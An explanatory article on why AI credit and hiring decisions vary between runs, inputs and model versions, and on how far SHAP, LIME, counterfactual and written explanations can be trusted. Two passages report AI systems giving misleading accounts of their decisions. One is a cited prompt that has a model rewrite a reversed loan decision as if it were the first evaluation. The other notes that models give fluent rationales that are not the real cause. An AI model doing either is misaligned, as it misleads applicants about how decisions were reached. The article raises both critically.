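# Inconsistent AI decisions and the explanations given for them: causes, tests and remedies

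## What an inconsistent decision is and what an explanation promises

Banks, employers and public agencies use computer models to make or prepare decisions about people. When a decision goes against someone, the organisation usually gives reasons, which imply that a similar case would get the same result. With some models, that isn't true. A decision is inconsistent if it could have come out differently even though nothing relevant had changed. An explanation of such a decision can mislead the person who receives it, even if every statement in it is true of the run that produced the decision.

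Ruth, a hypothetical applicant, asks a bank for a four-year loan of £10,000. She earns £30,000 a year and has one late payment on her record. The bank refuses her.

The refusal comes from a model, a program that turns the facts in her file (its features, such as income, past payments and the length of the loan) into an output. In training, an algorithm adjusted the model's internal numbers until its outputs fitted the records of past borrowers. For each new file, the model estimates the risk that the borrower will not repay, and the bank compares this score with two thresholds. It approves loans below 0.45, sends those between 0.45 and 0.55 for review, and refuses those at 0.55 or above. Ruth scores 0.558, so the bank refuses her loan.

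Ruth is fictional, but her score of 0.558 comes from a real applicant. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, fitted a credit model to data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, and used exactly these cut-offs.

### Four ways her outcome could differ

If the bank runs the identical file again, Han's model gives the same score because it is a fixed calculation. The score was identical in all ten runs.

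A large language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text, behaves differently. It produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls this choice. At zero the software takes the most probable token; at higher settings less probable tokens come up more often. If the model gives "refuse" a probability of 70% and "refer" 30%, and the software draws in those proportions, about three runs in ten will send Ruth's file on for review. Run-to-run variation means different outputs from one fixed model on exactly the same input.

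Current models make inconsistent decisions. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had two language models score 572 CVs seven times each. The label "fit" or "not fit" differed from a CV's usual label 1.7% of the time with GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.6% with GPT-6 Luna. Shortlists varied far more, with 18% of the usual top five dropping out in an average run with Sol and 30% with Luna, partly because coarse scores produced ties at the cut-off. Lowering the temperature was not an option, since these models accept only the default setting while they reason. In lending, Han ran Claude Opus 5 960 times over 32 constructed financial cases, and one run turned a clear credit approval into a referral. One event is too few to estimate a rate. But the model gave a plausible reason for the referral, a single missed payment, and a reader who saw only that run would have had no cause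 to doubt it.

Ruth could make the same point in her covering note by writing "I paid late once, when I changed jobs" or "My only late payment coincided with a change of employment". The two versions are near-identical cases, which are inputs that differ only in ways that should not matter to the decision. A model that takes only numbers as input does not process the wording, but it can still receive near-identical cases, such as incomes of £30,000 and £30,010.

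Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, measured the effect of wording on decisions about consumer-finance complaints. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, suggesting writers of different age, education, status and place, under instructions to keep every fact. Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary action and money. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. These rates may be larger than they look, because the prompt gave the historical share of complaints ending in money as only about 3%. Two other language models, used as auditors, flagged material changes to the facts in 3.3% and 11.7% of rewrites, but the disagreement persisted among rewrites that neither flagged.

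The bank could also retrain its model on the same records with the same code. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the model's internal numbers, and a number called the random seed fixes those choices. (A seed can fix a language model's draws of tokens in the same way.) A different seed gives a different model, often just as accurate, which might score Ruth at 0.54. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) notes that a competing model, equally good on average, might have approved an applicant whom the lender's chosen model refused. This is called predictive multiplicity, which *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) defines as the ability of a prediction problem to admit competing models with conflicting predictions.

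The number of people affected by inconsistent decisions varies widely. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of several medical-image classifiers, changing only the random starting values of the last layer. The share of images on which the copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell images to 50% for one set of breast ultrasounds. A lender can't assume either figure applies to its own models and has to measure the rate itself.

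The last possibility is that the bank updates the model by adding newer records to the training data and refitting it, without changing the code or thresholds. When Han did this, the score of the applicant who had Ruth's score fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, and the refusal became a referral. Of 1,937 applicants held back for testing, 23 got a different decision. The share of cases whose decision changes when one version replaces another is called churn, and here it was 1.2%. A standard measure of how well the scores rank good and bad risks barely changed, from 0.7901 to 0.7899, so a bank monitoring only that measure would have missed the changed decisions. The 23 decisions changed because those applicants had all started within 0.0161 of a threshold; their scores moved no further than a typical applicant's.

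The four causes can't be ranked by these percentages because the studies measure inconsistency differently. Lockfisch and colleagues count an image as unstable if just one of 50 models gives a different output from the rest, whereas Priest compares two versions at a time and Han compares two models once.

### What each kind of explanation would tell her

Ruth asks why. If nobody can read the model's workings directly, the bank has to give her a post-hoc explanation, an account of the decision produced after the fact. Credit risk modellers usually fit whichever model performs best and explain it afterwards with SHAP or LIME, a practice that *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) calls close to a default. Both are feature attribution methods, which give each feature a number for its contribution to the output.

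*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. SHAP starts from the model's average output and divides the difference between that average and Ruth's score among her features. She might learn that the four-year term added 0.09 to her estimated risk and that her long credit history subtracted 0.03.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), generates random variants of a case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model's behaviour close to the original case. It would give Ruth a short list of features that push for or against refusal in files like hers, each with a weight.

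A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this kind of explanation and used a refused loan as its example. The paper's figures fit Ruth's case, so she would learn that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000 a year instead of £30,000.

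The remaining kind of explanation is the written reason, which a language model gives in words for its own output. Ruth might read that her income is low for a loan of this length and that the late payment counted against her. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) includes prompts for writing such reasons. One instructs a model to redo a loan decision that came out wrong, list the main reasons for any refusal in plain language, and write to the applicant as if this were the first evaluation. The applicant could not tell from that message that an earlier run had reached the opposite decision.

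A written reason is also less likely to be the real one than its fluency suggests. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a model may give a coherent rationale for a choice without identifying what led to it.

Some letters explaining a decision are written by a different model from the one that made it. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) prints a notice by Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a refused applicant, citing a 70% risk against a 25% threshold and a 48-month term against an average of about 18 months among approved applicants. The notice reads well, but Claude only put the deciding model's explanation into prose. This step can introduce errors of its own. In a case that Pratama and Tseng audited, the language model received four factors with their directions and reversed three, so that factors that had lowered the applicant's risk appeared as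 reasons against them. One case with a small model does not give a failure rate, but it does show that the prose needs its own check.

### What she will take the explanation to mean

Suppose the bank tells Ruth that the four-year term counted most against her. She will conclude that a shorter loan would help her chances, and that other people on her income who ask for four years are refused too. The bank wrote neither of those things, but both are natural readings of its explanation.

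*Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*, by Dix, Turchi and colleagues, takes up an argument by Myers and Chater that people expect explanations to hold over time. If a man says he chose sausages for lunch because he prefers them to poultry, his friends expect him to choose sausages next time. An explanation that fits only one occasion would hardly count as an explanation. A formal standard would need to specify how many similar cases an explanation must fit and how similar they must be.

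This expectation matters because people act on explanations. Wachter and colleagues want an explanation to help the person affected understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a better result. All three uses depend on stable decisions. If a second run of the same file would have sent Ruth to a reviewer, the four-year term does not explain the refusal, because the term was the same both times. If she contests the decision after an update, the bank may be defending one that its current model would not make. Advice about what to change is the most affected by model changes. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a counterfactual explanation relies on the model not changing before the applicant returns. Ruth could spend two years getting her salary to £45,000 and find that the model's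 threshold has changed.

Explanations can also differ when the decisions are the same. Two applicants with similar files, both refused, may receive quite different reasons. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, identify several possible causes. The explanation method may use random sampling, as LIME does. The model's behaviour may change sharply between the two files, in which case a faithful explanation should change too. Or files that look similar to the reader may not be similar for the model. The reader cannot tell which of these has happened, and may take the difference as proof that the system is unfair.

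### Consistency, accuracy and justified difference

Consistency is about whether the decision would come out the same; accuracy is about whether it is right. They come apart in both directions.

Lockfisch and colleagues sort their images into those that every model classifies correctly, those on which the models disagree, and those that every model gets wrong in the same way. The errors in the last group are perfectly stable, so comparing more models of the same kind will not expose them. Han reports an even starker case from lending, in which a small language model at temperature zero repeated itself word for word on 32 real credit applications. It gets a perfect score on a test of repeatability alone, but it approved all 32 applications, including 12 that the earlier credit model had refused.

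A model can be right on average while its decisions about individuals are unstable. Among the 1,000 image models in Lockfisch and colleagues' main experiments, a statistical test could distinguish only two from the best model in their group, yet the diagnosis for some patients depended on the random seed.

Separating a decision's consistency from its correctness is useful in practice. A bank that refuses Ruth a loan will never learn whether she would have repaid it, but it can still find out whether its model would refuse her again.

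Two decisions can also differ for good reason. If Ruth's neighbour has the same file without the late payment and gets the loan, the outcomes differ because of a relevant fact, and a model that ignored it would be worse. Dix and colleagues call such cases justified inconsistency. Priest tested for it by changing the facts in complaints while keeping the style the same. One version added a documented bank error, and another made the problem the writer's own mistake. All three systems' responses varied with wording, but they responded between 49 and 387 times more strongly to the facts than to the style.

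Somebody has to decide which differences are relevant, and it is safer to do so before seeing any results. Priest decided in advance that vocabulary, grammar and politeness should not affect the remedy, while evidence and severity of harm should. A bank needs a similar list for loan files.

Inconsistency is harder to judge when a model has been updated. Dix and colleagues give the example of a doctor who changes her advice after reading a new study, which is part of her job. A model refitted on more data may likewise have good grounds for a new answer. Even when the new decision is justified, the explanation given for the old one may no longer apply.

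Anyone who has to explain Ruth's refusal, or judge the bank's explanation of it, therefore starts by setting a standard for which cases count as like hers and how often they must come out the same way. The next step is to test the decisions, because an explanation of the refusal can't be more stable than the refusal itself. The explanation then needs its own test, since stable decisions can come with false or shifting reasons. The remedy can only be chosen after these tests, because a fix for decisions that vary between repeated runs doesn't address changes caused by an update. What the bank can honestly tell Ruth depends on all these steps, so it comes last.

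## What an explanation requires of the decisions around it

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, use the explanation to decide which applicants are comparable to Ruth. If the bank says it refused her because of her high debt ratio, the comparable applicants are the others with a high debt ratio, and the bank can count how many of them it refused.

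### Counting the cases that fit a reason

Suppose the reason given in the letter is that Ruth's debt ratio, the share of her income that goes on repaying debts, is above 0.4. Of the 200 applicants with a ratio above 0.4, the bank refused 150 and approved 50. The sufficiency of the reason is the share of cases fitting it that received the same decision as Ruth, which is 150 out of 200, or 0.75. (When Dasgupta and colleagues estimate this from data, they leave out the case they are explaining, which gives 149 out of 199, also 0.75 after rounding.) A reader who took the letter to mean that a ratio above 0.4 leads to refusal would be wrong about one in four of these applicants.

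Their other measure, consistency, counts only the cases that received the same explanation. Write $f(x)$ for the decision on case $x$ and $e(x)$ for its explanation, and let $x'$ be another case drawn at random from the population that the system serves. Then

$$\text{sufficiency}(x)=\Pr\big(f(x')=f(x)\;\big|\;e(x)\text{ applies to }x'\big)$$

$$\text{consistency}(x)=\Pr\big(f(x')=f(x)\;\big|\;e(x')=e(x)\big)$$

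In the paper's example, a program labels a photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra. Consistency covers the other photographs whose labels the program explained by a zebra. Sufficiency covers every photograph that contains a zebra, including one whose label the program explained by a baobab tree.

Consistency is a nearly useless test of a refusal letter. The bank sends reasons only to people it has refused, so everyone who received the reason "debt ratio above 0.4" got the same decision, and consistency is 1 regardless of how the bank treated other applicants. The 50 approved applicants affect only the sufficiency figure.

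"Consistency" and "sufficiency" both have other meanings in this field. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe an older measure, also called sufficiency, which is the drop in a model's score when the input keeps only the features named as the reason, so a low value is good. SHAP also has a "consistency" property, which *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) restates: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, the feature's attribution must not fall. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, lists the Dasgupta measure as sufficiency but describes matching cases by their explanations, which is consistency. Anyone who reports a figure under either name should give the formula with it.

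A bank can usually raise sufficiency by making the reason more specific. Dasgupta and colleagues show this with Anchors, a method that explains a decision by a rule about a few features. In their example, a model used census data to predict that a 38-year-old farm worker earned no more than 50,000 dollars. A loose rule fitted 7,438 people in the test data, and 95% of them got the same prediction. A stricter rule fitted only 1,690 people, and 98% of them got that prediction. But the stricter rule included a limit on the record's statistical weight in the survey, which a farm worker would not recognise as a reason.

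A sufficiency of 0.75 also means little without a comparison. If the bank refuses 70% of all applicants, a high debt ratio hardly separates Ruth from the others. For comparison, Dasgupta and colleagues included a deliberately poor explainer, which gave the first word of a film review as the reason for a model's classification of it. Its estimated sufficiency was 0.48, against 0.71 for giving the word with the largest weight in the model. The figure also depends on the population, so a bank that starts lending to students has to estimate it again. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency in one group and SHAP in the other.

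Run-to-run variation limits how sufficient any explanation can be. Ruth's own file fits every true explanation of her refusal. If a language model refuses that file in 70% of runs, an explanation that repeated the whole file would fit only exact copies of it and have a sufficiency of 0.7. Adding detail can't raise that number, because the explanation already includes everything in the file.

### Why SHAP passes the consistency test automatically

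SHAP values are averages of changes in the model's score. To find the value for one feature, the method computes the score with only some of the features known, filling in the rest with stand-ins such as typical values, and then checks how the score moves when it adds the feature. With $d$ features, the value for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x_S)\big]$$

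Here $f$ is the model's score, $S$ runs over every set of features that leaves out $i$, and $x_S$ is the file with only the features in $S$ known. If features are added one at a time, the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. For each feature $i$, the fractions sum to 1 over all sets $S$.

Suppose a model uses two features, Ruth's income and the length of her loan. Her score is 0.40 with neither known, 0.44 with only her income, 0.47 with only the loan's length, and 0.558 with both. Adding the length raises the score by 0.07 if it is added first and by 0.118 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.094. Adding income raises the score by 0.04 or 0.088, so its SHAP value is 0.064. The two values sum to 0.158, which is exactly the difference between 0.40 and 0.558.

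SHAP values sum to the score minus a constant, so two applicants with exactly the same SHAP values have the same score and get the same decision from any fixed model. SHAP therefore has perfect consistency by construction, however erratic the model is.

Near-identical cases can still get different explanations. An applicant whose file matches Ruth's except that he earns £10 more might also score 0.558, but with values of 0.020 for the loan's length and 0.138 for income. These have the same total as hers, so the arithmetic is correct. The bank would tell Ruth that the length of the loan counted most against her and tell him that his income did. The consistency measure never compares the two because their explanations differ.

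The automatic pass also applies only to exact SHAP values. Most letters would list a few main reasons, and two people with the same list can have different totals and different decisions. When Dasgupta and colleagues reduced SHAP values to the signs of the top five features, estimated consistency ranged from 0.35 to 0.89 across six datasets. These estimates are hard to interpret because the estimator gives zero to any explanation that occurs only once. For the same reason, it gave unrounded SHAP values 0.03 or less, although their true consistency is 1. LIME doesn't guarantee consistency even before rounding, because it can simplify two different files to the same description and give them the same explanation even though the model treats them differently.

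### From smooth scores to stable explanations

Ruth and the man with £10 more need a guarantee that similar files get similar explanations. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) derives one from the model's smoothness, meaning how little its score can change when its input changes slightly.

They treat each file as a list of $d$ numbers and measure the distance between two files as $\|x-x'\|_p=(\sum_i|x_i-x_i'|^p)^{1/p}$, which is ordinary straight-line distance when $p=2$. A Lipschitz constant $L$ is a cap on how steeply the score can change: the scores of two files differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. Since complicated models rarely come with a useful cap that holds everywhere, Khan and colleagues use a version that allows exceptions. A model is probabilistically Lipschitz if, for random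 pairs of files no more than $r$ apart,

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|_p\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The matching quantity for explanations is explainer astuteness, the probability that two files no more than $r$ apart get explanations no more than $\lambda$ times as far apart:

$$A_{r,\lambda}=\Pr\big(\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_p\le \lambda\,\|x-x'\|_p\;\big|\;\|x-x'\|_p\le r\big)$$

Their theorem for SHAP connects the two with $\lambda = 2d^{1/p}L$. The proof is short:

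1. Subtract the SHAP formula for $x'$ from the formula for $x$. For each set $S$, this leaves the gap between the two files' scores with feature $i$ known and the gap with it unknown.
2. The size of a sum can't exceed the sum of the sizes. So the change in $\phi_i$ is at most the weighted average of the first kind of gap plus the weighted average of the second.
3. The weights sum to 1, so neither average can exceed the largest gap for any set of known features. The SHAP value changes by at most twice that gap.
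4. Blanking out the same features in both files can't move the files further apart. Smoothness therefore caps the gap at $L\,\|x-x'\|_p$, and each SHAP value changes by at most $2L\,\|x-x'\|_p$.
5. There are $d$ such values, and a list of $d$ numbers no larger than $m$ has length at most $d^{1/p}m$. This gives the factor $2d^{1/p}L$.

For a model with 16 features, straight-line distance and $L=0.5$, the factor is $2\times 4\times 0.5=4$. If two files are 0.01 apart, their scores differ by at most 0.005, each SHAP value by at most 0.01, and the whole list of values by at most 0.04. A letter that ranks its reasons could still change. One value can fall by 0.01 while another rises by 0.01, so two features whose values are less than 0.02 apart may swap places.

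The fourth step requires the model to be smooth on files with features blanked out, which no applicant submits. Khan and colleagues therefore have to assume that smoothness on submitted files carries over to these. If it carries over only partly, the guarantee holds with a probability lower than $1-\alpha$. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, instead assume that the model is smooth everywhere. They get the same factor when the stand-in values are fixed or drawn without regard to the known features. If the method draws stand-ins that fit the known features, $L$ becomes $L+2BM$, where $B$ is an upper bound on the size of the score and $M$ describes how fast the likely values of the unknown features shift as the known ones change. $M$ can be very large when one feature nearly determines another. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026)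 likewise finds that SHAP meets several stability conditions only under restrictive assumptions, including a smooth model.

The bound is also loose. Khan and colleagues tested it on 84 combinations of dataset, model and explanation method, and explanations were more stable than it predicted in every one. The average margin ranged from 0.003 to 0.761 on a scale from 0 to 1. A bank whose bound suggests unstable explanations may therefore still have fairly stable ones.

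For the same reason, the theorem guarantees stable explanations when the model is smooth but doesn't show that they are unstable when it is rough. A single steep stretch can make $L$ large even if it is nowhere near Ruth's file. However, SHAP values can be stable only if the model is, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out. Under SHAP's sum rule, if two near-identical files score 0.10 apart, their SHAP values must differ by 0.10 in total, so an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong. When the scores agree, as with Ruth and the man who earns £10 more, the model's roughness doesn't settle whether the explanations are stable, and someone has to look at the explanations themselves.

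All of this applies to scores, but a bank makes decisions by comparing scores with thresholds. Two files 0.01 apart could score 0.547 and 0.551. Those scores satisfy the bound, and the two applicants would get nearly the same SHAP values, yet with a threshold of 0.55 the bank would send one file for review and refuse the other. The decision has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps at the threshold, however small the change in score.

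Smoothness guarantees the same decision for similar files, but only within a range proportional to the score's distance from the threshold. Ruth's 0.558 is 0.008 above the cut-off, so with $L=0.5$ every file within 0.016 of hers is also refused. If the bank has rescaled income so that £100,000 counts as 1, this includes any applicant whose income is within £1,600 of hers and whose file is otherwise the same. For someone who scores 0.5501, the guarantee covers income differences of only up to £20.

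### Same decisions, unrelated explanations

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that two models can always make the same decisions and still have different gradients, so matching decisions do not guarantee similar reasons. A gradient is the slope of the score in each feature at a given point, and many attribution methods for neural networks use it to rank features.

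Their theorem applies to any two-way classifier and any unrelated function $g$ that is continuous, piecewise differentiable and bounded above and below. For each such pair, there is a second classifier that gives every input the same label as the first but has the same gradient as $g$ everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip around the decision boundary.

The construction is simple for a loan decision. Suppose the first model refuses anyone whose debt ratio is above 0.4 and approves everyone else. The second model refuses when its score is positive. Let $g$ be the applicant's income, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For applicants with a ratio above 0.4, the score is $g+0.1$, which lies between 0.1 and 1.1. For the others, it is $g-1.1$, which lies between −1.1 and −0.1. Close to the boundary, the score is multiplied by a factor proportional to the distance from the boundary. This brings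 the score to zero at a ratio of 0.4, so the two pieces join without a jump.

The second model refuses exactly the same people as the first. But adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change a slope, so away from the boundary the second model's gradient is that of $g$. According to a gradient explanation, the debt ratio would have no influence and a higher income would push applicants towards refusal. These statements correctly describe the slope of the score but don't explain why anyone was refused.

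A constructed example shows only what is possible, but Black and colleagues also found large differences in attributions between ordinary retrained models. The theorem is about gradients, whereas SHAP compares scores at points far apart, so in this example SHAP would reflect the jump of 1.2 in the score when the debt ratio crosses 0.4.

SHAP guarantees similar explanations for two models if their scores are close, but not if only their decisions match. Lin and colleagues proved that if two models' scores never differ by more than some amount, their SHAP values differ by at most $2\sqrt{d}$ times that amount, where $d$ is the number of features. For 16 features and scores within 0.01 of each other, the limit is 0.08. The scores must also be this close on the artificial files that SHAP creates by replacing some of an applicant's features with stand-ins, unless the method picks stand-ins that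 keep the file realistic. A bank that compares two versions of its model only on real applicants has not checked this condition. Close scores don't guarantee similar gradients, because a ripple of height 0.001 barely changes the score but can have any slope.

A bank that retrains its model and finds every decision unchanged has therefore learned nothing yet about whether last year's explanations still hold.

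### Explaining one decision only

The bank could object that a letter about one decision by one model should not have to pass these tests. Ruth's SHAP values are correct for the calculation behind her decision, and they stay correct whatever result her neighbour gets or next year's model gives. American lending rules partly support the objection. Shanklin and colleagues explain that a lender must name the factors it actually scored but need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

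Shanklin and colleagues also give a more general reason to take the objection seriously. They argue that an explanation must make a definite claim before anyone can judge its accuracy, and that the usual kinds don't. A list of features may mean that the decision depended on them, or that they were enough to produce it. SHAP values may serve to predict what happens when a feature changes, to rank features, or just to choose which reasons to print. The bank can choose a narrow reading, provided the person who gets the letter knows which one it chose.

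On the narrowest reading, though, an explanation covers only one case and explains nothing. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an explanation as a simple rule together with the region of cases it covers, and measures how often the rule and the model disagree inside that region. If the region contains only Ruth's file, the error is zero, but the explanation is worthless because it contains only the fact that the model refused her.

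Narrow explanations are also harder for outsiders to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that when an auditor sees only decisions and explanations, the number of cases needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population each explanation covers. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that when every explanation is unique, no finite sample can distinguish a system whose sufficiency is 1 from one whose sufficiency is 0.5. Ruth would have to trust the bank's explanation or find someone with access to the model who could run altered versions of her file.

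SHAP describes the model's behavior on many inputs, even when it explains a single decision. With 16 features, it uses the model's scores for $2^{16}$, or 65,536, versions of Ruth's file, nearly all with something blanked out. A defender of the narrow reading can leave out the other applicants but still needs the model to behave sensibly on files that nobody submitted.

An explanation of this kind is still useful. Ruth may conclude that this model, given this file, produced this score, and that the listed values account for the gap between her score and the reference. If the stand-ins are fixed values, she may also conclude that the model responds, for at least some inputs, to any feature with a nonzero listed value. If the letter mentions a late payment she never made, she can catch the mistake and have the record corrected, regardless of how other applicants were treated. The explanation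 can also reveal that the model uses a feature the bank should not have used.

It doesn't support conclusions about other applicants, repeat runs or later versions of the model. Ruth can't even infer that a shorter term would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for reasonably flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at such questions. Raising a feature that has a positive SHAP value may not raise the score, and changing one with a SHAP value of zero may still affect it.

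Shanklin and colleagues give a credit example of how this goes wrong. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. SHAP splits the 4 points equally between the short history and the heavy credit use, giving each 2, so a letter limited to two reasons lists the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

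Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about what would happen after a particular change by running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. If Ruth wants to know whether a three-year loan would have been approved, the bank can change the term in her file to three years and run the model on it. The answer applies to the version of the model that the bank ran.

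## Running the identical case again

The bank can find out whether it would have approved a three-year loan by running Ruth's altered file, but one run is enough only if a second would give the same result. A credit model that performs a fixed calculation will always give the same result for the same file. If the bank uses a language model instead, the answer can change because the software may choose tokens at random, and because the probabilities behind that choice can shift slightly between runs.

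### Random choices

The probabilities of the possible next tokens come from raw scores that the model computes. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the earlier split of 70% for "refuse" and 30% for "refer" holds at a temperature of 1, it becomes 84% to 16% at 0.5 and 97% to 3% at 0.25. The formula does not apply at zero, where the software picks "refuse".

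Fixing the random seed makes the draws repeatable, but the output repeats only if the model, its full input, the settings and the numerical details of the computation also stay the same (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). A bank that rents its model from a provider usually can't control the numerical details.

A low temperature makes the answer more repeatable without making the case clearer. If "refuse" leads by 51% to 49%, the software will refuse almost every time at temperature zero, and nobody at the bank will see how close the alternative was. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and called the answer consistent if at least nine of the ten matched. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, was consistent on 79% of general-knowledge questions at a temperature of 0.3 and on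 50% at 1.0. Of its consistent answers, 73% were right at the lower temperature and 86% at the higher one. Consistency at a high temperature is thus better evidence that an answer is right than consistency at a low one.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

In 2023, *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* found that ChatGPT could write different programs for the same request even at temperature zero. Researchers disagreed about the cause. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested eight sets of multiple-choice questions and also found that outputs varied under settings that should have made them identical. Changing top-p, a setting that limits which tokens the software may draw, made little difference.

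Horace He gave a detailed explanation in September 2025, in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It begins with rounding. A computer stores most numbers with a limited count of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Write 1e20 for a 1 followed by 20 zeros. Then

- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is so small compared with 1e20 that rounding removes it before the subtraction. He also shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times and added them up after each shuffle. The true total was zero, but he got 102 different results, all extremely close to zero.

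A language model's scores come from very long sums, so the order of addition affects their last digits. When Horace He multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results were identical to the last digit, because the standard software adds in a set order as long as the workload is the same. He found that the popular explanation for changes in the order accounts for very little. According to that explanation, the chip's many cores work at the same time and whichever finishes first adds its part first.

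A server processes several requests together as a batch, and the batch size changes with the number of customers. With a large batch, each core can do whole sums for its own share of the requests. With a small one, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a single sum among several cores and combine the partial totals at the end, which changes the order of addition. The sums for Ruth's file could be added in one order on a busy Monday morning and in another at midnight. No data from other customers' files is mixed into hers, but her scores can still differ slightly. Such a system lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's output does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. The bank can't see how busy its provider's server is, so the variation looks random to the bank.

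A tiny difference in scores usually has no effect on the output, but it matters when two tokens are nearly tied. With two tokens, the formula above implies that a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their scores moves the first token's probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points, while a probability of 99% moves by only 0.1 points.

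Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured this effect on four open models and four types of chip. They ran each prompt 50 times per setting, alongside other prompts in batches of 2 to 16. The raw scores varied by similar amounts at every level of probability. The probabilities shifted noticeably between about 0.2 and 0.8 (the paper's abstract says 0.1 to 0.9) and hardly at all near 0 or 1. Variation increased with batch size but not with model size. About 90% of the recorded probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%.

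At temperature zero, even a shift of that size changes the output only if another token overtakes the leading one. A token that falls from 75% to 70% is still chosen, but one that falls from 51% to 46% may not be. At higher temperatures, every shift slightly changes the odds of which token is drawn. Fu and colleagues suggest estimating the risk from the token probabilities of a single run instead of repeating the case many times. This would take less computation, but it requires a provider that discloses the probabilities, and nobody has yet shown how well it predicts changed decisions.

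Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so once two runs differ by one token, they continue from different texts. In He's main test, Qwen3-235B, a large open model, received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and later near-ties split the larger group repeatedly. When He switched to software that keeps the order of addition constant, all 1,000 texts matched.

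Queens is part of New York City, so both birthplaces are right, and the 80 texts don't amount to 80 different answers. Whether a loan decision changes between runs depends largely on how much the model writes before it decides. A near-tie between tokens can change the result in only one place if the first token is the verdict, but in hundreds of places if the model first writes a page of reasoning. The verdict may then depend on which line of reasoning the model took in that run.

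### How to run the test

To test its own system, the bank first keeps everything it can the same between runs: the model version, the settings and the complete text the model receives. Hydari and Iqbal list several changes easily mistaken for variation in the model, such as a database that returns a newer record, a search that finds different documents, or a time-out that triggers a retry. If the system looks up Ruth's credit history each time, the bank should save the result once and reuse it in every run.

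It then sends the same file many times, as separate requests and at different times of day, since requests sent together are likely to meet the same server load. Some services may also store an earlier answer and return it without running the model again, which would make any system look perfectly repeatable. Pinhanez and colleagues tested only open models for this reason.

Finally, the bank counts the decisions for each file, ignoring differences in wording and recording unusable outputs separately. Its overall approval rate can't replace this count, because the rate could stay steady while many applicants' decisions switched between approval and rejection. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 64.5% on average at the lowest temperature, and its total varied by only about 0.2 percentage points between the ten rounds, yet it failed the consistency test on 21% of the questions. *Validating Formal Specifications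 with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 in writing test cases for 43 software requirements. It succeeded about 96% of the time in each of three runs, but the number of valid tests changed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

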